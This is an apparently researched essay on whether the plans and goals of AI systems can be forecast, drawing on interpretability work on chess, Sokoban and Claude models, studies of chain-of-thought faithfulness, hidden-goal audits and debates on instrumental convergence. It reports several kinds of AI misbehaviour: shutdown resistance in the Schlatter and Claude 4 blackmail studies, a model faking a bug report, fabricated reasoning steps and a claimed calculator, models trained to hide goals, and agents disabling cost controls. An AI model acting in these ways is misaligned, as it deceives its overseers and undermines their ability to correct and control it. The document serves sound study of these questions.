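In 27% of the about 32,000 hard puzzles in the study's solved and forgotten sets, one of Leela's layers found the winning move but the network on its own did not play it. A forecaster who knew that Leela looks ahead, and predicted that it would play any winning move a layer had found, would have been wrong in those puzzles. Look-ahead does affect the output, but so do other parts of the network, and researchers who have identified one algorithm do not automatically know how much weight its answer gets.

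The forecaster's account was incomplete. One that also covered caution, and the balance between caution and look-ahead, would predict the quiet moves. But researchers have only partial accounts, even for the Sokoban network, and it's hard to tell from a partial account what is missing. Before anyone looked at the puzzles Leela gets wrong, the evidence for look-ahead contained no sign of the override, because Jenner and colleagues had deliberately left those puzzles out.

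### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players are familiar with threats, king safety and looking ahead. The earlier study that found Stockfish's concepts inside AlphaZero also looked for concepts people had already named. A network might also rely on ideas that people haven't named, and a forecaster who doesn't know an idea will have trouble predicting the moves that follow from it.

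Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they write as a list of numbers v. For each concept they solved a problem of the form

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that the concept constraints hold

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small pushes many of these numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints can concern a single position or a sequence of positions. For sequences, the method uses AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so that it can find a concept behind a whole plan.

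The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by checking whether it helped another AI system that didn't yet have it. A concept counted as new if it contained information present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but not in its representation of human games. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

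In one example, most players would take on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, only this plan keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues tested how well four top grandmasters found the concept-based moves, showed them examples with AlphaZero's choices, and then tested them again. The grandmasters improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people less in its concepts than in when it applies them, because human players learn strong expectations about which concepts matter in which positions.

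Participants succeeded in this test by choosing the same moves as AlphaZero, so it in effect tested whether people can learn to predict a superhuman system's moves. Apparently they can, to some extent. But four people, all among the best players in the world, are too few to reliably estimate the size of the benefit or show how it would vary between players. Comparing scores before and after also can't easily separate learning a concept from getting used to this type of puzzle. The study could not have found knowledge that doesn't correspond to a single direction in AlphaZero's activity, and the researchers discarded any concept that proved hard to teach to a machine.

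### How much this helps to forecast the next move

If a forecaster has the network and can see the same board, the simplest way to predict the next move is to run the network. This requires no understanding of how the network works, and none of these studies offers a better method. A few of the Sokoban channels identify the next action almost perfectly, but they encode the action that the network is about to output anyway.

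The path channels are more useful for predicting distant moves, since they contain information about pushes up to fifty steps ahead. Even this advantage is limited, because Sokoban has no randomness. A forecaster could run a copy of the network on a copy of the puzzle and record every move. Reading the plan would help more where the forecaster can't reproduce the network's surroundings, for example because another player's replies are unknown, although the network may change its plan after those replies.

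Knowing the mechanism is most useful for situations outside the network's training. Taufeeque and colleagues explain why the network, trained on small boards, fails on a type of zigzag level when the grid is larger than 15 × 15. The numbers in the path channels fade as the route gets longer, so the two ends never meet. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 × 25. Someone who knew about this flaw could beat the system by giving it long, winding problems, without having to predict its individual moves, much as people have exploited flaws in Go programs.

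Reading Leela's layers can give a forecaster a short list of candidate moves, such as a sacrifice from a middle layer and a quiet move from the last one. The engine's choice among them can depend on how much search its operator allows. That setting is outside the network, so an adversary could change it from one day to the next without retraining.

Forecasters who lack an adversary's parameters can't probe its network or intervene on it, and may have to study a similar network instead. Results from the five Sokoban networks suggest that this could work, but all five shared a design, a game and a training procedure, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a different type of network may learn a different algorithm.

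The other possibility is to study the adversary's past behaviour. People who went through AlphaZero's games by hand noticed that it tends to advance the pawns at the edge of the board. Knowing this makes such a move a better guess, but isn't enough to predict when it will come. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that experts can get further with well-chosen examples, though in that study the researchers needed AlphaZero's network and search to choose them.

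## What a language model's internals and stated reasoning reveal of its plans

Unlike a chess network, a language model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Forecasters can look for its plans both in this text and in its internal activity. The text is far easier to read, but the model may have reached its answer in a different way from the one the text describes.

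### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes a rhyming poem, it often picks the rhyme for a line before writing the line, even though it produces text one token at a time.

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they trained a second network to approximate the activity of the first using 30 million features, which are units that are usually inactive and often correspond to something people can name. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the final word.

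The word "it" at the end of the first line switched on features for the sound of the rhyme. Those features switched on others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features later contributed to the last word of that line and, through features that are active before comparisons, to the word "like" in the middle. The model was apparently writing the line so that it could end with "rabbit".

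Since the second network is only an approximation, the researchers tested this account by intervening on Claude itself, as others had done with game-playing networks. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and switched on a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, switching on "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally ended the next line with "night", but with "green" switched on, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

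Someone reading the model's features at the line break could have named two likely endings for the next line before the model began writing it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

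It's also unclear how many models do this. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could use probes to detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), and more clearly in larger models. But when they intervened, only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. *What's the plan?* seems to conflict with this, since its interventions changed the rhyme in many models. Both results could be right if a model can follow a plan that researchers insert even though it doesn't normally make one.

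*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines planning more strictly: a model plans only if the same internal representation causes both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model might write "an" rather than "a" because it is going to write "accountant". By this standard, some models plan in simple cases, but in rhyming couplets even large ones "seldom plan far ahead".

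### Reading words the model hasn't written

Lindsey's method requires a very large second network and a lot of interpretation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues used a less demanding tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal activity directly into a ranked list of words. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

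For each position t in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U converts this list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The lens measures how a slight change to the list at an earlier layer ℓ would change the final list, at the same position or a later one t′. It averages this effect over positions and a thousand texts:

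J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read the activity at layer ℓ, the researchers multiply the list by J_ℓ, rescale it and apply W_U. In an average context, this activity would make the model more likely to write the highest-scoring tokens, now or later. Because of the averaging, the method picks up concepts that the model can write about, even if it never mentions them in this text.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal activity, the answer became "6". They did the same with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new step in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

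The lens also detected a planned rhyme. After a first line that ended in "night", it showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the intervention also altered the word before the rhyme. The stricter definition of planning requires this kind of effect.

The part of the activity that the lens can read, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, typically holds about 25 active tokens at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activity. Yet this kind of reasoning depends mostly on it. For 90 questions, the researchers derived a representation of the intermediate step without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61%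 of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed.

They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience about how information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent.

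Two safety tests suggest how this might help a forecaster. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that hinted at deception. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. While the model was still reading, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail", and then "threat" and "survival".

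A forecaster who took those words for an intention would have been wrong. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six such prompts, partly because it recognised a test. Words in the J-space may stand for options that the model goes on to reject, or even for something it is trying to avoid, since instructions to ignore a concept sometimes brought that concept into the J-space.

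### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when a question required the model to count the characters.

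The researchers describe the processing that bypasses the J-space as automatic, and warn that misbehaviour might bypass it too if reinforced enough in training. They can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. The lens may therefore not show the strategies that an AI adversary has practised most in training, which would make its actions harder to foresee.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that a model will read) shows up as two separate words. A plan whose main idea has no one-word name may not show up clearly. The output is also a list of words without grammar. A reader can guess how "spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together, but a plan for a complicated task depends on who does what and in which order, which the list doesn't show. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and the lens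 shows mostly noise for about the first third of the layers.

### When the stated reasoning isn't the real reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. Its explanation described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Internally, however, one group of features had estimated the sum while another had worked out the last digit from a memorised result for 6 + 9. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and that skill is separate from the skill of adding.

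That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that comes before an answer can be misleading too. In one problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. In another, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude then worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its written steps to reach the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the root and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

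The model already had an answer when it wrote out the cosine calculation, and it chose steps that would lead to that answer, much as it picks a rhyme and then writes a line to end on it. A person reading the calculation would have thought the result was still undecided.

Researchers measure how common this is by slipping a misleading hint into a question, selecting the cases where it influenced the answer, and checking whether the model acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases from 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in their final answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have found the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the answers.

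The 88% is encouraging, but it can't safely be applied to other situations because the gap between reasoning and answers varied greatly with the model and the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, perhaps because the harmful hints conflicted with its own working. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have even said they saw no hints in a question while using them to answer it.

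Models may sometimes know when their written reasoning is bad. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which models had taken an illogical shortcut without admitting it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own answers in a separate session, it labelled a step as clearly illogical in all 13 answers where people had confirmed such an error. The researchers think this suggests that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms among the 69 questions it checked, so it may just have been quick to call a step illogical.

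### Why long tasks are different

There is a good argument that a model has to put much of its thinking into text when a task is long enough. If one step of a calculation needs the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer, so a network with D layers can do at most D such steps in sequence before it has to write a token. Gurnee and colleagues saw this ordering in Opus 4.5 as it solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 near the end.

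The model can look up internal results from earlier positions in the text, but only from lower layers, so it still can't exceed D steps. To go further, it must write a token and read it back at the first layer. If it writes n tokens, the longest possible chain grows to roughly n × D steps.

Gurnee and colleagues also have some experimental evidence for this. They suppressed the most active words in Sonnet 4.5's J-space while the model solved school mathematics problems. Its performance held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. This is probably because the written steps contained results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally, so the text was part of the calculation.

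The hint experiments provide little evidence about the reasoning a model writes during long tasks. A model can use a hint with hardly any computation and without writing anything, but it couldn't work through several hours of programming that way. So a forecaster who reads its reasoning during such work has a decent chance of learning which files it intends to change next, or what it will try if a test fails.

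This argument shows only that the model must write something. People may not understand the text, and it may leave out something they need to know. *Lie to Me* refers to work that separates faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer) from monitorability (whether a reader can use the text to detect what matters). A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor. The purpose of a long task is often simple enough that the model doesn't need to write it down, even if it writes down every step.

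According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that reading its models' chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and several of those researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

A defender outside the developer has less evidence, because an adversary will normally keep its system's chain of thought as private as its parameters. The defender then sees only the system's messages and actions, which in the 12-model study would have left out most of the acknowledgements. A defender who obtained a copy of the model could run it and read both its reasoning and its J-space, but only for situations the defender thought to try.

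## Why behaviour does not reveal which goal was learned

Someone who can run a copy of an adversary's system can observe how it behaves in situations they set up, but inferring its goal from that behaviour is risky. Two systems can act alike in every test and still have different goals, and the difference may show only in a situation that nobody tested.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels of this game. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the trained network reached it reliably.

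When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues something other than its training objective. It differs from reward hacking, which raises a system's score, because this network's score fell. The network also had not become incompetent, or it would have died or got stuck on the way.

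Running to the right had earned the full reward in every training level, so training did not push the network to look for the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce substitute goals like this when they are easier to learn than the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that gets better at predicting the results of its actions may just pursue the wrong goal more competently.

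The score can also hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and compared the network with a baseline player that ignored the coin. The baseline still collected the coin 55.50% of the time, because it often lay in the player's path. The trained network did only 3.63 points better, and even that difference may come from its skill at staying alive. An observer who counted coins would have seen the network collect nearly 60% of them, and might well have concluded that it was looking for them.

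Even "run to the right" is a guess about the learned goal, since the network could have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the player pass through the wall. The network reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. But their training method also uses a second network to estimate future reward, and its estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the intended goal from the same games.

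In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make a network collect them anywhere. But these fixes worked because the developers already knew which two goals they needed to separate. A forecaster who wants to find out an adversary's goal by testing likewise needs a list of candidate goals and a situation in which they lead to different actions.

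### A perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser

The experiment with the wall relied on the natural assumption that the network was good at achieving whatever goal it had learned. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on this assumption. The paper is about learning people's preferences from their behaviour, but its basic argument applies to any agent.

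They split an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation. The planner p turns that reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer can see at most the agent's policy, π. Suppose the observer knows π perfectly, and the agent always goes right at a point in a game where it can go left or right. One explanation is that its reward function, R, gives 1 for right and 0 for left, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. Another is that its reward function is −R, which gives −1 for right and 0 for left, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. The action that scores highest under R always scores lowest under −R, so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act identically in every situation. The maximiser always gets what it prefers and the minimiser never does, but an observer can't tell from behaviour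 which of the two the agent is.

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. R could then be zero everywhere, in which case the agent would have no preferences at all.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The maximiser and minimiser explanations differ by only two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. The explanation that gives the agent no preferences is nearly as short as a correct explanation can be, because every correct one must contain enough information to produce π, and this one contains hardly anything else.

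They also argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it would have to describe both what the person wants and the biases that get in the way. If so, simplicity favours the absurd explanations. They don't prove this, and the argument seems weaker for machines. A program that plays almost perfectly may have a short and sensible description, because it makes few mistakes to explain.

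To infer preferences, then, an observer has to add assumptions that observation can't supply. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, which means that it chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's value:

P(a) ∝ exp(value of a)

This assumption rules out the perfect minimiser. People make similar assumptions about each other, which is why they often agree about what somebody wants. The assumption is reasonable for a trained system too, since training kept behaviour that scored well. But it doesn't show which goal was learned in CoinRun, because a competent coin-seeker and a competent right-runner would both have done well in training.

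Reading an agent's decision procedure may help identify its goal when its actions fit more than one. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing, and judges from his confidence that he will probably win. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could see that she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

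But we would have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. In a neural network, researchers use probes and interventions to find this out.

A forecaster who knew the whole policy wouldn't need to know the goal, because all these explanations predict the same actions. In practice he has seen only a small sample of the policy, and he uses his idea of the goal to predict what the system will do in new situations.

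### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

Researchers can measure how well auditing works by giving a model a goal and asking others to find it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a study from the same year in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an exploitable reward to train a model to pursue a hidden objective, then evaluated how much various auditing techniques helped to diagnose the problem.

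Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

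With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, another model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well overall. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

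Success also depended greatly on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when the model had also undergone the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer who wants to hide a behaviour can choose the training method that makes it hardest to find.

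These figures probably understate what a good team could do, since a stronger model or a human expert might investigate better than Haiku. But ten guesses are generous, and some of the behaviours, like flattery, turn up in ordinary conversation. A goal that rarely affects a system's actions would be harder to find. Most of the useful tools also require a copy of the model or unusually free access to it.

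Another approach is to ask the model about its goals. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code could describe this tendency when asked. *Spilling the Beans* goes further and trains a model to report its own objectives. This method doesn't require reading the model's internal activity, but it does require training the model, which an adversary is unlikely to allow.

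### Narrow training, broad changes

The CoinRun network learned a goal related to the game, but language models can generalise much further from what they were taught. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with deliberate security flaws, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that most of the broader misbehaviour in that study disappeared when the researchers presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. Only the apparent intention behind the code differed. Someone who saw just the code that the two models had learned to write could hardly have guessed which one would behave maliciously in other tasks.

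How often such models misbehave depends heavily on the test questions. In the 2026 paper's experiments, the rate was 27.7%. The paper attributes this misbehaviour to something like a bad character that the model already contained before the extra training, in the form of a few directions in its internal activity. Removing these directions throughout the extra training reduced the rate to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had received no extra training raised it to as much as 45.4%.

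*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar characters in four open models and traced them to web stories about villains and domination. Training on artificial questions and answers with the same content reliably made a model malicious, but training on the stories themselves did not. So even a forecaster who had read an adversary's training data would have trouble predicting its effect.

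According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the extra training both shifts a model towards a worse character and damages its ability to keep different characters apart. A model that has become erratic should be harder to predict than one that consistently plays a villain.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" feature that could be used to predict whether a model would misbehave in this way, and found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. This helps developers correct a faulty model, but it makes a rival's model harder to predict, because a little training can broadly change behaviour that someone has spent months studying.

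### Predicting without knowing the goal

There is still a good argument that we can predict something about a system whose goal we don't know. Whatever it is trying to do, it will probably need resources, access to other systems, and time to operate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they help with a wide range of final goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a modest example from Atari video games, where staying alive is useful both to a player that wants to finish the game and to one that is only curious.

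In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the argument more precise by treating an agent's unknown goal as a random draw in which every outcome is equally likely to be the preferred one. Suppose that an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and then choose among three others. Continuing to run is best in three of the four equally likely cases. Keeping options open is useful for most goals because the preferred outcome is more likely to be among those still available.

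Turner and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks we can learn little from it about real systems, partly because it relies on counting states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with many harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as ones where it counts sheep. If there are ten of them in the example above, the same reasoning implies that the agent will prefer to be locked away in ten cases out of thirteen. It seems far more plausible that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do than that adding such states would make AI systems safe.

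Training also doesn't draw goals at random. Human writing and further training shape a language model's goals, so how most conceivable goals would rank shutting down is weak evidence of how the model's goals would rank it.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the argument assumes an agent with one overriding goal, whereas a chatbot picks its answers from plausible continuations of a conversation.

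These are strong objections to Thorstad's main target, the claim that AI systems will probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. A security team can use a much weaker prediction, such as that an intruding agent will probably look for passwords, and the argument for this doesn't depend on counting imaginary goals. But even this kind of prediction is rough. Tarsney, who thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence, proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power unless we know something about its goal. If an agent has to choose between money and access to a computer network, the theory may not predict which it will take. He expects the theory to predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

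### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some experiments seem to confirm that AI systems try to keep running. In a well-known one, discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5, as we saw, never tried this in similar scenarios, so the behaviour doesn't carry over reliably from one model to its successor.

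Thorstad also examines a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to continue between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the user told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

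The models that resisted shutdown may simply have been unsure which instruction to follow, since they had also been told to solve the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions on how to shut down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, which should have made a system that valued its own survival resist harder.

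Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid such ambiguity in *Instrumental Choices* by giving ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to save a machine-learning run that a cost limit was about to end. It could export the results and ask for an extension, or disable the cost control. Each task had eight versions, which varied things like the rules and the stakes. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

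Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. But when the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that a model could complete the task only by breaking the rules, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. This is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts, since the models turned to forbidden resources and controls when their task required it. The study can't show why, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the behaviour isn't necessarily strategic planning against human interests. Even with the approved procedure blocked, the models kept to the rules in most runs, so a forecast that an AI agent would take whatever helped it would usually have been wrong.

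## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

A forecaster may know an adversary's goal exactly, as anyone playing a chess program does. If the program is much better than he is, he can't predict its next move, but he can be confident that it will win.

Anyone who could always predict a game-playing program's moves could play as well as the program. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work about advanced AI, states the general rule that in any field too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one without a machine's help. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once proposed a story about a person with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

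Under Vingean uncertainty, the more a forecaster learns about a program's strength, the surer he becomes that it will win and the less sure he becomes of its next move.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose a forecaster has no idea which of White's 20 legal opening moves Deep Blue will play, so he gives each a 5% chance. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses every move at random, using the probabilities the forecaster would give for Deep Blue in the same position. His forecasts for the two players' moves are therefore identical on every turn, yet he should expect Deep Blue to beat almost anyone and RandomBlue to lose to almost anyone.

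His forecast of the result combines two things:

P(win) = Σ P(m) × P(win | m)

P(m) is the probability of move m, P(win | m) is the probability of winning after the player chooses it, and the sum runs over all legal moves. P(m) is 0.05 for both players. But Deep Blue chose m because its search scored m above the 19 alternatives, so the choice is evidence that m is good, even if it looks bad. RandomBlue's choice is no evidence of that, so a move that looks bad when RandomBlue plays it is probably bad. The commentators who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake judged it by how it looked and didn't count AlphaGo's choice as evidence that it was good.

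Even with a better forecaster, RandomBlue would still play worse than Deep Blue. Suppose a grandmaster predicts Deep Blue's moves well, but in each position assigns a total probability of 5% to losing moves because he can't be sure that they lose. RandomBlue then plays a losing move once every 20 turns on average, and avoids them for 40 turns in only 13% of games (0.95⁴⁰). Deep Blue might avoid them in nearly all games.

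Strictly speaking, the forecaster's beliefs contradict each other. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the rules of chess determine who has won. If he forecasts the same move probabilities for Deep Blue and RandomBlue in every position, and their opponent plays the same way against both, then the probabilities of the winning games must add up to the same total for each. A reasoner who could do that sum would notice the conflict. He could also work out which moves were good, so he would give them more than 5% when Deep Blue was playing. People can't do the sum because there are far too many possible games. A forecaster with limited time does better to accept the contradiction than to give up his well-founded belief about the result.

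### What the impossibility proof covers

Yampolskiy turns Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so he concludes that no person can accurately predict them.

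This seems right for a person who predicts every decision in their head. But anyone with a copy of a chess program can usually see its next move by running the copy, and can use the copy to play just as well. That doesn't contradict the definition, which compares the superintelligence with people who don't have a copy of it. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry makes a similar point, that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Three minutes of its search would take a person about 700 years, so the principle is about forecasters who have much less computation available than the system they are forecasting.

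Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. The theorem is about programs in general, so one can still run a particular chess program and see which move it makes.

The proof also doesn't rule out forecasts that are usually right. Someone who could predict 90% of a stronger player's moves might still play much worse, because the other 10% could include the moves that decide games. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance and claims only that their accuracy is limited, but the proof doesn't establish where the limit lies. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes whose details can be predicted only by running them are still predictable at a coarser level. A forecast of who will win a chess game is similarly coarse.

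### A method nobody can name

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this reasoning to AI systems that act in the real world. They can't predict Stockfish 17's moves, but they can easily predict that it would beat them at chess. They argue that as AI systems get smarter, their behavior will likewise become harder to predict in detail, while it will become easier to predict that they will reach whatever outcome they are steering towards.

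If a superintelligence were steering towards something that people had to prevent, we should expect to lose without being able to say in advance how. A chess beginner can't describe how Stockfish will beat him either, so a critic who asks exactly what the superintelligence would do hasn't given a reason to expect that we would win.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that we might not recognise a winning method even if we saw it. Someone in the 11th century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics it relies on.

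Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would have a winning method, and a 10% chance that we would work it out in advance if it did. If we try and fail, the 50% drops only to 47%, so our failure is hardly any evidence that no method exists. It isn't evidence that one does exist either, so the 50% estimate needs some other basis. For Stockfish, a similar figure comes from an enormous number of games, but there is no record of conflicts between people and a superintelligence.

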